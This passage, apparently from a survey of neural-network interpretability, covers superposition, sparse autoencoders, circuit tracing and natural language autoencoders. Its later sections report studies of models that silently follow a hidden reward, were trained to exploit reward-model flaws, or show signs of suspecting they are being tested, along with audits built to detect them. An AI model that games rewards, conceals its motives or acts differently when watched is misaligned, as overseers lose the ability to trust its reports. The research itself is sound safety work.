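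The difference is large for a network with a million features, 20 of them present at a time. Suppose we allow an error of up to one half, which still lets us tell present features from absent ones. The formula in Garg and colleagues' proof then gives a width of about 103,000 for a linear map that works on every combination. Vompa's formula gives about 3,100 for a map that works on a given combination 99% of the time, if there is no other noise. Neither is the minimum possible width, but Llama 3 8B's layers, with 4,096 activations, fall between them. A layer of that width could be readable on nearly all ordinary text and still fail on some combinations.

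Garg and colleagues prove that adding an offset and a ReLU to the linear map barely reduces the width needed to handle every combination. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so it can't correct cases where interference makes a feature's reading higher when the feature is absent than when it is present. The ReLU greatly improved the average in the two-flag example because bad combinations were rare.

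The number of features present at once limits a layer much more than the total number does. If the number present at once is fixed, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. But the feature directions also have to be suitable, because features present together can interfere. Suppose three features have directions at 120 degrees to one another in a plane. A ReLU readout is exact whenever only one is present, but if all three have the same value, their directions cancel and the layer's activations are the same as if none were present. The guarantees also assume that the directions are known, whereas in a trained network people have to estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder.

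### Storing and computing

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, such as whether an application has both a bankruptcy and a fraud alert, and this takes more room than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute n of these "both present" answers. If few of the answers are "yes" at a time, storing them takes a width that grows only with log n. Computing them takes more width if one network design must be able to compute any ordered list of n such answers, depending on its parameter settings. Specifying the list takes about n log n bits, and a layer of width m has about m² parameters, so with a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision, m must grow at least as fast as √(n log n). Computing a hundred times as many answers therefore takes more than ten times the width. A particular list may need much less,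 because the theorem applies to designs that must be able to compute every list.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn to compute in superposition. They trained networks to output the absolute value of each input, which normally takes two neurons per input. When the inputs were rare, the networks shared neurons among them. Later evidence is less straightforward. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. It did better than it could have by handling 50 perfectly and ignoring the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the setup had mixed the inputs into the target outputs, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. On the task without mixing, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a network trained with the usual squared error handled only half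 the inputs. They got it to share neurons among inputs only by penalising large errors more heavily.

A computed feature can be readable but unused, like activation B in the loan network. Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random networks allow a linear readout of whether any given pair of inputs is present, even without training. A probe that detects "bankruptcy and fraud alert" may therefore have found a feature that training did not create and that the decision does not depend on.

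Superposition can also mislead people who read a network's connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a network that passes information about 4,096 words and word fragments through 256 dimensions. Multiplying out its parameters gives the direct connection between any two of them. The strongest connection from "IN" pushes the prediction towards "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is a side effect of squeezing so many connections through a narrow layer, and other parts of the network normally outweigh it. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every strength. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the prediction error by only 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). Someone who explained this network's predictions by its strongest connections would sometimes cite ones that never help.

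### A compression ratio

To measure superposition in networks whose features nobody knows in advance, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, first use a sparse autoencoder to estimate the features. They then calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and define

$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

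where H is the entropy of the shares, N is the number of neurons and F is the "effective" number of features. If a layer of two neurons stores five features with equal shares, F is 5 and the ratio ψ is 2.5. If one feature accounts for 60% of the activation and the other four for 10% each, H is about 1.23, F about 3.4 and ψ about 1.7. Bereska and colleagues regard a ratio above 1 as lossy compression, because they interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference.

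That interpretation is hard to take literally. Five features that vary independently need five dimensions to avoid overlap, even if the network seldom uses some of them. The ratio also doesn't measure whether anyone can recover the features. In the two-flag example, it would be 2 even if each flag were present half the time, and the ReLU readout would then do no better than always guessing the average. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the ratio to compare networks, not as an absolute count, because it depends on the autoencoder's size and settings.

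Estimating the ratio through autoencoders seems to work for comparisons. On 100 toy networks with known features, the estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the ratios calculated from the networks' parameters. Dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random, reduced the effective number of features by up to half, perhaps because the networks had to store each feature in several places.

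In the most relevant experiment, Bereska and colleagues compressed networks that reverse or sort short sequences into fewer and fewer dimensions. The ratio rose to about 1 and went no higher. With further compression, the networks lost features and eventually stopped working. The likely reason is that these tasks use most of their features on every input, so the networks cannot take advantage of features being rarely active.

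### Attacks on superposition

An attacker can create combinations of features that rarely occur in a network's inputs. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and the network ignores readings below 0.3. If five of them are fully present, they add at most 0.25 to the target's reading, which is too little to have an effect. But if an attacker raises all 100 by just 0.1, they add 0.5, and the network responds as if the target were present. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models' vulnerability to small changes of this kind more than tripled as superposition formed.

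Stevinson and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly in small networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence. They used the overlaps between class directions to calculate which small change to the input would do the most damage. Standard attack software found almost the same changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. Attacks designed for one network worked on another 5% of the time when the data allowed the networks to arrange their directions differently, and 98% of the time when it led to similar arrangements. Shi and colleagues report that none of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the layer had a dimension for every class.

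*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) defends the stronger view that superposition is a main cause of such vulnerability in general. If superposition fully explained the vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that this training sometimes increases it. In image classifiers with two classes, the effective number of features rose, up to doubling, while with ten classes it fell by as much as 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. Their measure is indirect, so this doesn't refute the stronger view, but it makes a simple link between superposition and vulnerability unlikely outside toy models.

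One can therefore recover the grounds for a decision despite superposition, provided that the features seldom occur together and one uses the right kind of readout. A lender can't infer either condition from good average results. Before citing a stored feature as the reason for a refusal, it should test the readout on applicants with unusual combinations of features, where most of the errors will occur.

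## Do features recovered from a network show what it used?

A readout can be right about every applicant and still describe something that played no part in the decisions, as with activation B in the loan network. Interventions show which activations the network used. Setting B to zero for every applicant changes no decisions, while setting A to zero makes the network refuse everyone.

Probes have the same limitation, because the network may not rely on what a probe finds. Researchers fit probes to activations from labelled inputs, such as texts marked French or not French. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons that detect French text. Switching off one of these neurons increased the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

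Probes can succeed on untrained networks in practice as well as in theory. Karvonen and colleagues studied networks that learn from written records of chess games. A probe on a network with random parameters scored 0.89 at predicting whether a player could still castle, probably because castling rights correlate with the number of moves played.

Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The table illustrates the levels with the claim that the loan network represents whether income is at least 30,000.

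| Level | What a researcher must show | In the loan network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations improve a guess about the feature | If A is 2, income must be sufficient |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of readout recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | Half of A + C − B gives the answer exactly |
| 3. Identification | The activations alone reveal the feature's direction | Finding (1, 0, 1) without knowing the rule |
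| 4. Functional substitution | Reconstructed activations preserve the network's behaviour | Rebuilding A, B and C from three recovered features leaves every decision the same |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes the behaviour by the claimed route | Subtracting (1, 0, 1) turns any approval into a refusal |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the effects of changes that nobody used in working it out | "The network adds A and C and approves at 3" predicts the effect of any new edit |

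A probe supports a claim at level 1 or 2. Evidence for a higher level does not always support the lower ones, since an experiment can show that a direction affects behaviour without showing that it is one of the network's own features.

### Learning a dictionary

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for, and a lender may not know what its network has learned. Other methods examine the activations without choosing a feature in advance. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared two of these on AlexNet, an image classifier. Principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, captured more of what the network does than individual neurons did, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. But a layer has no more principal components than dimensions, so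 they can't give every feature its own direction when the layer is in superposition.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that learns a larger dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. For a layer's activations h, its encoder and decoder compute

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c$$

Each column of D is a direction in the dictionary, and each entry of z is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction ĥ. Researchers often call the entries of z latents, because whether they match the network's own features is an open question. Training adjusts U, D and the offsets b and c to minimise the average of

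$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents, weighted by λ, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the largest latents. One dictionary for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which about 12 million are ever active.

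The latents come without names. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use a typical procedure for labelling them. They show a language model up to 15 passages on which a latent is most active and ask for a short description. A second copy of the model then uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent. Half of them do, and the score is the share of the 100 passages that the model classifies correctly.

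A test called RAVEL checks what the latents do by swapping them. Given the sentence "Paris is in France", the experimenter replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with the corresponding ones for "Tokyo" and lets the model continue. The edit succeeds if the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

A latent's label can be a poor guide to its effects. In a May 2026 experiment by Shi and colleagues, a language model had to work out which of three to five similar-looking latents would steer a given prompt. When it saw only the passages that activated each latent most, its average score was 0.457, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Seeing which later latents each one affected improved the score to 0.381.

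Interventions on latents can still show what a model used. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender predicted the answer perfectly. They found 67 latents that influenced the classifier, and a person reviewed them and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group the classifier did worst on rose from 24% to 76%. Switching off 55 random latents left it at 24%. This is good evidence at level 5, though the person knew in advance what kind of bias to look for. In a larger model, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 18% to 50%.

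### Why sparsity alone goes wrong

The training objective rewards sparsity, which favours ever wider dictionaries. For example, suppose the eight combinations of answers in the loan network are equally common, and compare two dictionaries that both reconstruct A, B and C exactly. One has a latent for each of the three answers, so an average application activates 1.5 latents. The other has a latent for each of the seven combinations with at least one "yes", so at most one is active at a time and the average is 0.875. The second dictionary is sparser, but it merely gives each type of application a number. With enough latents, an SAE could do the same for every text in its training data.

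*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes minimising description length instead. It treats an SAE as a two-part code, in which the sender transmits the decoder once and then the latents for each input. If each latent has its own code, a dictionary with one latent for each of the three answers takes 1 bit per latent, or 3 bits per application. In a dictionary with one latent for each of the seven combinations, each latent is active one time in eight and takes 0.54 bits, or 3.8 bits per application in total. Minimising description length therefore selects the dictionary of answers, which is the one a person would choose.

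The calculation depends on coding each latent separately. No two of the seven are ever active together, so a code that used this fact would also need only 3 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such codes by requiring "independent additivity", which means that understanding each latent separately is enough to understand several together. Without this property, a realistic dictionary would be too large for anyone to understand, since 25,000 latents form more than 300 million pairs.

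For a real model, they use a rougher bound. If an average of L₀ latents out of D are active, each needs B bits for its value and log₂ D bits to identify it, so

$$\text{description length} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

An SAE for GPT-2 with 65 active latents out of 25,000 needs 1,405 bits per token (a word or word fragment) at 7 bits per value. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds, and the correct figure is about 2,006. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest code, but it is the only one of the three that loses information.

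An experiment on handwritten digits compared SAEs with equal reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones learned something close to whole digits from the training data. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share.

Description length also gives a rule for when to split one feature into several. In the discussion of superposition, two rare warning flags, a bankruptcy and a fraud alert, each appeared on 5% of applications. An SAE can use one latent for each flag, or three latents for bankruptcy only, fraud alert only, and both. Splitting is always sparser, because an applicant with both flags then activates one latent instead of two. But if the flags are independent, two latents give a slightly shorter description, at 0.573 bits per application against 0.577. If two-fifths of the people with one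 flag also have the other, three latents give the shorter description, at 0.530 bits, because the combination is common enough to justify its own latent.

### What the reconstruction preserves

Two SAEs can also match in both sparsity and reconstruction error while losing different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this with a two-dimensional example. One reconstruction preserves the first of two readouts and distorts the second, and the other reconstruction does the reverse. A lender comparing two SAEs by their reconstruction error could therefore miss that only one preserves the information about bankruptcies.

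Deshpande adds a term to the loss that compares probes fitted to the original activations with probes fitted to the reconstruction. On GPT-2, this reduced the disagreement between the probes by 10.6% to 11.4% in three pairs of runs, without increasing the reconstruction error, but only about two-thirds of random targets clearly improved. Training can also protect specific readouts if the developer specifies them in advance. In an artificial test, this reduced their distortion by 25%.

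These are all gains at level 2. The experimenter refits the probes after compression, but the network's later layers are unchanged and may not be able to use the reconstruction. The new SAEs did worse than ordinary ones on a task where GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. In a test on another model, they did no better than ordinary ones at concentrating named concepts in a few latents.

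### Latents that change, split or go silent

If latents were the network's own features, retraining an SAE from a different random start should find them again, and it often does. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison of two dictionaries with 3,072 latents each, in which 94% of the latents in the first had a close match in the second. But the result depends on the training objective. Dictionaries that Braun and colleagues trained only to preserve the network's output differed from run to run.

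Gerasimov and colleagues looked at which latents reappear when training is repeated with different random seeds. The stable ones carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had weak individual effects and mainly responded to rare surface details of the text, yet as a group they occupied much the same subspace (the set of all combinations of certain directions) in every run. A label for one unstable latent therefore depends partly on the random seed, which makes it a poor reason to cite in a refusal letter.

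Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. Autoencoders with different built-in assumptions learned different dictionaries but recovered the same subspace of the input. They attribute part of the trouble with SAEs to the curved shapes of many concepts. For instance, language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, and an SAE may cover such a shape with many latents that each respond to a small part of it. Latents in a bilinear autoencoder depend on products of activations, so a single latent can pick out a whole ellipsoid.

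Splitting can also happen when the features in the data have no finer parts. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two features in 100 dimensions and found that a random dictionary of 1,000 latents did better on the usual objective than the best dictionary of two, across a wide range of settings for the sparsity penalty. In GPT-2, they found a binary property spread over at least ten latents, most of which made no sense to a reader.

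In a related failure called absorption, a latent fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover. Suppose every applicant with a bankruptcy also has a missed payment. An SAE with a separate latent for each would have to activate both for a bankrupt applicant. It can lower its sparsity penalty by building the missed-payment direction into the bankruptcy latent without changing the reconstruction. The missed-payment latent then stays inactive for bankrupt applicants, who have the worst payment records, and a list of their active latents will omit missed payments.

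Chanin and colleagues found a real case of absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. One latent responded to words that begin with S, but not to "short". Another latent, specific to "short", contributed to the model's score for the letter S instead. Removing the "short" latent lowered that score, relative to other letters, by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Absorption violates the requirement that each latent be understandable separately, because interpreting the "S" latent correctly requires knowing its exceptions. One newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, makes the first part of the dictionary reconstruct the activations on its own. It reduced the measured rate of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05.

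Finally, every dictionary leaves something out. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Engels and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that about 19% of the variance in Gemma 2 9B would remain unexplained however wide the dictionary became. A component with a small share of the variance can still have a large effect. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, a component with only 6% to 7% of the variance in a model's representation of a concept had most of the influence. Swapping that component for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when everything else was swapped instead.

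### Dictionaries that barely learn

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can detect when an SAE has not found the network's features. They began with artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them present at a time, and gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to recover nearly all of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

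They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at or near random values. The table gives the results for one design, averaged over three runs.

| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept from one latent | Editing facts (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
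| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on concept detection. The SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting values also scored 0.88 for its labels, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, there will be some that match almost any given concept by chance.

The result is somewhat weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares 0.69 with 0.72 on concept detection and 0.73 with 0.72 on editing, but those scores belong to two different restricted SAEs, and neither scores close to the unrestricted SAE on both tests. "Near" is also generous, because the rule only required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. That still lets a direction have a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions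 typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity with something learned to about 0.3. The detection and editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68, so the main point still holds.

The experiment undermines the tests, and Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that they are not giving a verdict against SAEs. Each restricted SAE still learned its remaining parameters. Shi and colleagues add that the editing test was informative at only one of the three layers studied, because all the scores at the other two were close to 0.5. SAEs do score differently on more demanding tests. When Makelov and colleagues used latents to control which name GPT-2 chose, dictionaries with fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. In the chess study, dictionaries from a trained network reconstructed the board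 with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries from a network with random parameters. A probe reached 0.98, so the dictionaries had found real information but not all of it.

Most of these failures concern claims at level 3. They mean that anyone who cites a latent as the basis for a decision needs to test that latent on that decision, however well the dictionary scores on benchmarks. They don't show that networks lack features, or that interventions on particular latents didn't have the effects experimenters observed.

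### Tracing a computation

An SAE describes the activations in one place, but explaining a decision also requires knowing how earlier features produce later ones. In a language model, much of this computation happens in MLPs, which are blocks of neurons that alternate with attention layers. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the same input, using a small number of active latents.

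Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, use a version whose latents can contribute to several layers. If x^ℓ is the input at layer ℓ, the latents a^ℓ and the imitation ŷ^ℓ of the MLP's output are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where JumpReLU changes values below a learned threshold to zero. They trained up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer language model and then swapped them in for all its MLPs. On prompts where the original model was right but not very confident, the substitute chose the same next token half the time. At level 4, that is a partial success.

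To study a single prompt, they make the substitute give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. They measure the transcoder's error at each point and add it back as a fixed term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others. The outputs match only because the error terms supply whatever the latents miss.

Freezing makes the direct effects between latents linear, so it is possible to add them up. The effect of latent s on latent t is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection:

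$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

All the effects on t add up to its input before the threshold. An attribution graph shows the latents as nodes and these effects as arrows. Because a full graph can have millions of arrows, Ameisen and colleagues prune it, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth.

The worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the acronym. The graph has three main paths. Latents for "Digital" promote latents for saying D first, those for "Analytics" promote latents for saying A second, and those for "Group" promote latents for saying G third. All three paths feed into latents for saying "DAG", which promote the answer. Other latents indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and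 that the N is already there.

The word "National" hardly appears in this account. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by influencing where the model attends, which the method holds fixed and doesn't explain. So a weak arrow from a word doesn't prove that the word was unimportant. Deleting the word and rerunning the original model would be a better test.

Ameisen and colleagues also check their graphs against the original model, since the substitute might reach the right answer by a different route. They push the original model's activations along a latent's direction and see whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts. The results generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. That supports particular arrows at level 5 and is the right sort of evidence for level 6, but the graphs are far from complete. Shi and colleagues note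 that 39% of the influence in unpruned graphs for the 18-layer model passed through error terms. When the team applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, they considered the insight it gave satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Taking the parameters apart

Connections between overlapping features mix useful computation with interference, so some researchers decompose the parameters instead of the activations. They look for simple components that add up to the original parameters, with only a few needed for any one input. In the loan network, the parameters that compute B would form a component that the network doesn't need to decide any loan application.

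The most ambitious version, by Bushnaq and colleagues in 2026, counts components as unimportant to an output only if removing them wholly or partly, in any combination, leaves that output unchanged. This resembles the logical idea of a sufficient reason, with parts of the network in place of facts about the applicant. They applied the method to a language model with about 67 million parameters and found roughly 6,500 to 7,000 components in use. That count stayed about the same when they varied the number of available components from half to four times the original number. With transcoders, the number of latents in use grew with the size of the dictionary, so their method seems less prone to splitting.

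Parameter decomposition is meant to reach level 6 but has not. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant components, they found combinations whose removal drastically changed the model's output. A lender whose network had the same problem could not rely on the decomposition to tell an applicant that the missed payment had played no part.

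## Can a network's activations or reasoning be put faithfully into words?

The latents and components that researchers extract from a network don't come with meanings, so someone has to work those out from examples. As a shortcut, researchers can train one language model to describe another's activations in English. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but either kind of account can be fluent and still be unfaithful to what the model computed.

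### From activations to English and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to examine its models before release. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses activations and rebuilds them, but it compresses them into a short passage of English.

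The method uses three copies of one language model. The target is the model under study, and training leaves it unchanged. It reads a text, and the researchers record the activations h of one layer at one token. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of h, with h itself inserted where the encoding of a token would normally go. It writes a description z of four or five short paragraphs without ever seeing the text that the target was reading. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and produces an estimate ĥ. Training minimises the average of

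$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor's training is ordinary supervised learning, with z as the input and h as the target. The verbaliser has to learn by trial and error, because a choice of words can't be adjusted by a tiny amount. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same h, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

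This objective doesn't require text that people can understand. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the verbaliser and reconstructor on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from this starting point. The readable style therefore comes from the summaries, and they acknowledge that these introduce unknown biases.

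They report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where h̄ is the average of h over many texts. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The initial training on summaries typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. English is therefore a lossy code for activations, and even the best of these descriptions lost about a fifth of the variance.

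### Changing the text to change the behaviour

Because the reconstructor turns any text into activations, researchers can edit a description and test what the edit does. Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and reconstructed activations from both versions. They then pushed the target's real activations in the direction of the difference:

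$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\hat h_{\text{edit}}-\hat h_{\text{orig}}}{\lVert \hat h_{\text{edit}}-\hat h_{\text{orig}}\rVert}$$

With a large enough α, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Replacing the activations outright with the edited reconstruction did not change this model's rhyme.

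That edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment is less open to that objection. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the team edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, the model gave odd answers more often than it did after a push in a random direction. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

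A case from Anthropic's safety testing comes closer to explaining a decision. Opus 4.6 had to answer an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account. Both numbers influenced the answer, but the 491 worked out earlier had more influence.

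### Audits

NLAs have been most useful for finding things nobody had thought to ask about. Anthropic tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the model that scores answers during training. The training produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and automated auditors tried to discover the motive behind them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the data that had taught the model these habits, auditors with NLAs succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. NLAs didn't help much in finding more of the habits themselves, and an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned the scoring model.

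Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations contained such signs on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of the ordinary conversations sampled. A transcript counted if the description for any one of 50 sampled tokens contained such a sign. This rule is arbitrary, so the percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model suspects it is being tested.

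### What a good reconstruction leaves unchecked

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. One description from the couplet experiment quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. When the team deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

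A reader can check a claim about the input against the input. Claims about what the model is doing are harder to check, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training objective doesn't check them at all. They imagine a description which claims that certain activations respond to apologetic wording, and also that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The claim about wording may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activations. If so, replacing the claim about bad news with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class would leave the score unchanged. Even when such a claim does affect the reconstruction, the objective rewards it for moving ĥ closer to h, whether or not it is true.

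Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and treating them as hypotheses to confirm by other methods, as they did in each case study. But they argue that the method works better than one would expect from its objective. The descriptions became more informative on tests with known answers, and generally agreed with the latents of sparse autoencoders. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, which is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording.

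Šekrst and Geld reply that the other methods are least available for the tasks people most want NLAs for, such as searching for hidden motives. For example, making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signs of suspicion. One would expect this if the model suspected a test, but activations that merely tracked stilted prompts would have changed in the same way. The experiment with rewards also doesn't settle whether the edited state was a belief, which is part of the dispute over whether models have reasons.

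The objection is right about the score, but editing the text is a partial remedy, which Šekrst and Geld themselves recommend. One can edit the doubtful claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support that claim. If it does, one can steer the target model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim implies.

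In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) carried out the first half of this check on a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model. The reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions, one at a time, with false alternatives. Only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction. That is a lower bound, because in a control test the method detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions preserved the score, but hiding their content words destroyed it, so the score seems to depend on the gist. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the gist, which suggests that many of the details were never in the activations.

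Dingeto found a different failure in small models trained on artificial stories. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on a false statement. A second reconstructor, trained separately, mostly ignored the coded statements but still responded to the true ones. The tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't exclude such a code, because it might survive translation into French, which would preserve the false statement. Dingeto's remedy is to train the target itself to keep chosen facts easy to read. This removed the codes in the artificial stories. In a small real language model, new verbalisers stated the chosen content correctly 44% to 46% of the time, up from almost never.

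### Predicting what the model would have done

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether NLA descriptions help an observer predict a model's behaviour, as faithful explanations should. Three of the four researchers also worked on the original NLA paper. In one of their cases, a model misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the code's two parameters, "max" and "min", had misled it. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

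They collected many such edits, including some that had made little difference, and had a stronger model predict which ones would change the behaviour. They always gave it the conversation, and in some runs they also let it use NLA descriptions at positions it chose. The descriptions didn't improve its predictions for either target model, and neither did sparse autoencoders. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

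This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants reasons. If a language model refused a loan to someone who had missed a payment, an NLA's description might include both facts without showing whether the refusal depended on the missed payment.

The method can still reveal information that the model doesn't report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing gave the open model Qwen3-8B some essays and asked for the writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. They also reduced false claims in the descriptions by rewarding accuracy near the end of training, whereas rewarding it throughout made the descriptions vague. With longer training, the reconstructions improved but the descriptions became less useful for working out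 how the model had approached a maths problem, perhaps because other details helped the reconstructor more.

### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The model writes it one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones, so the written steps can help determine the answer, though they aren't necessarily a full account of it. An NLA description, by contrast, comes from outside the target model and doesn't affect its answer unless someone uses the description to steer it.

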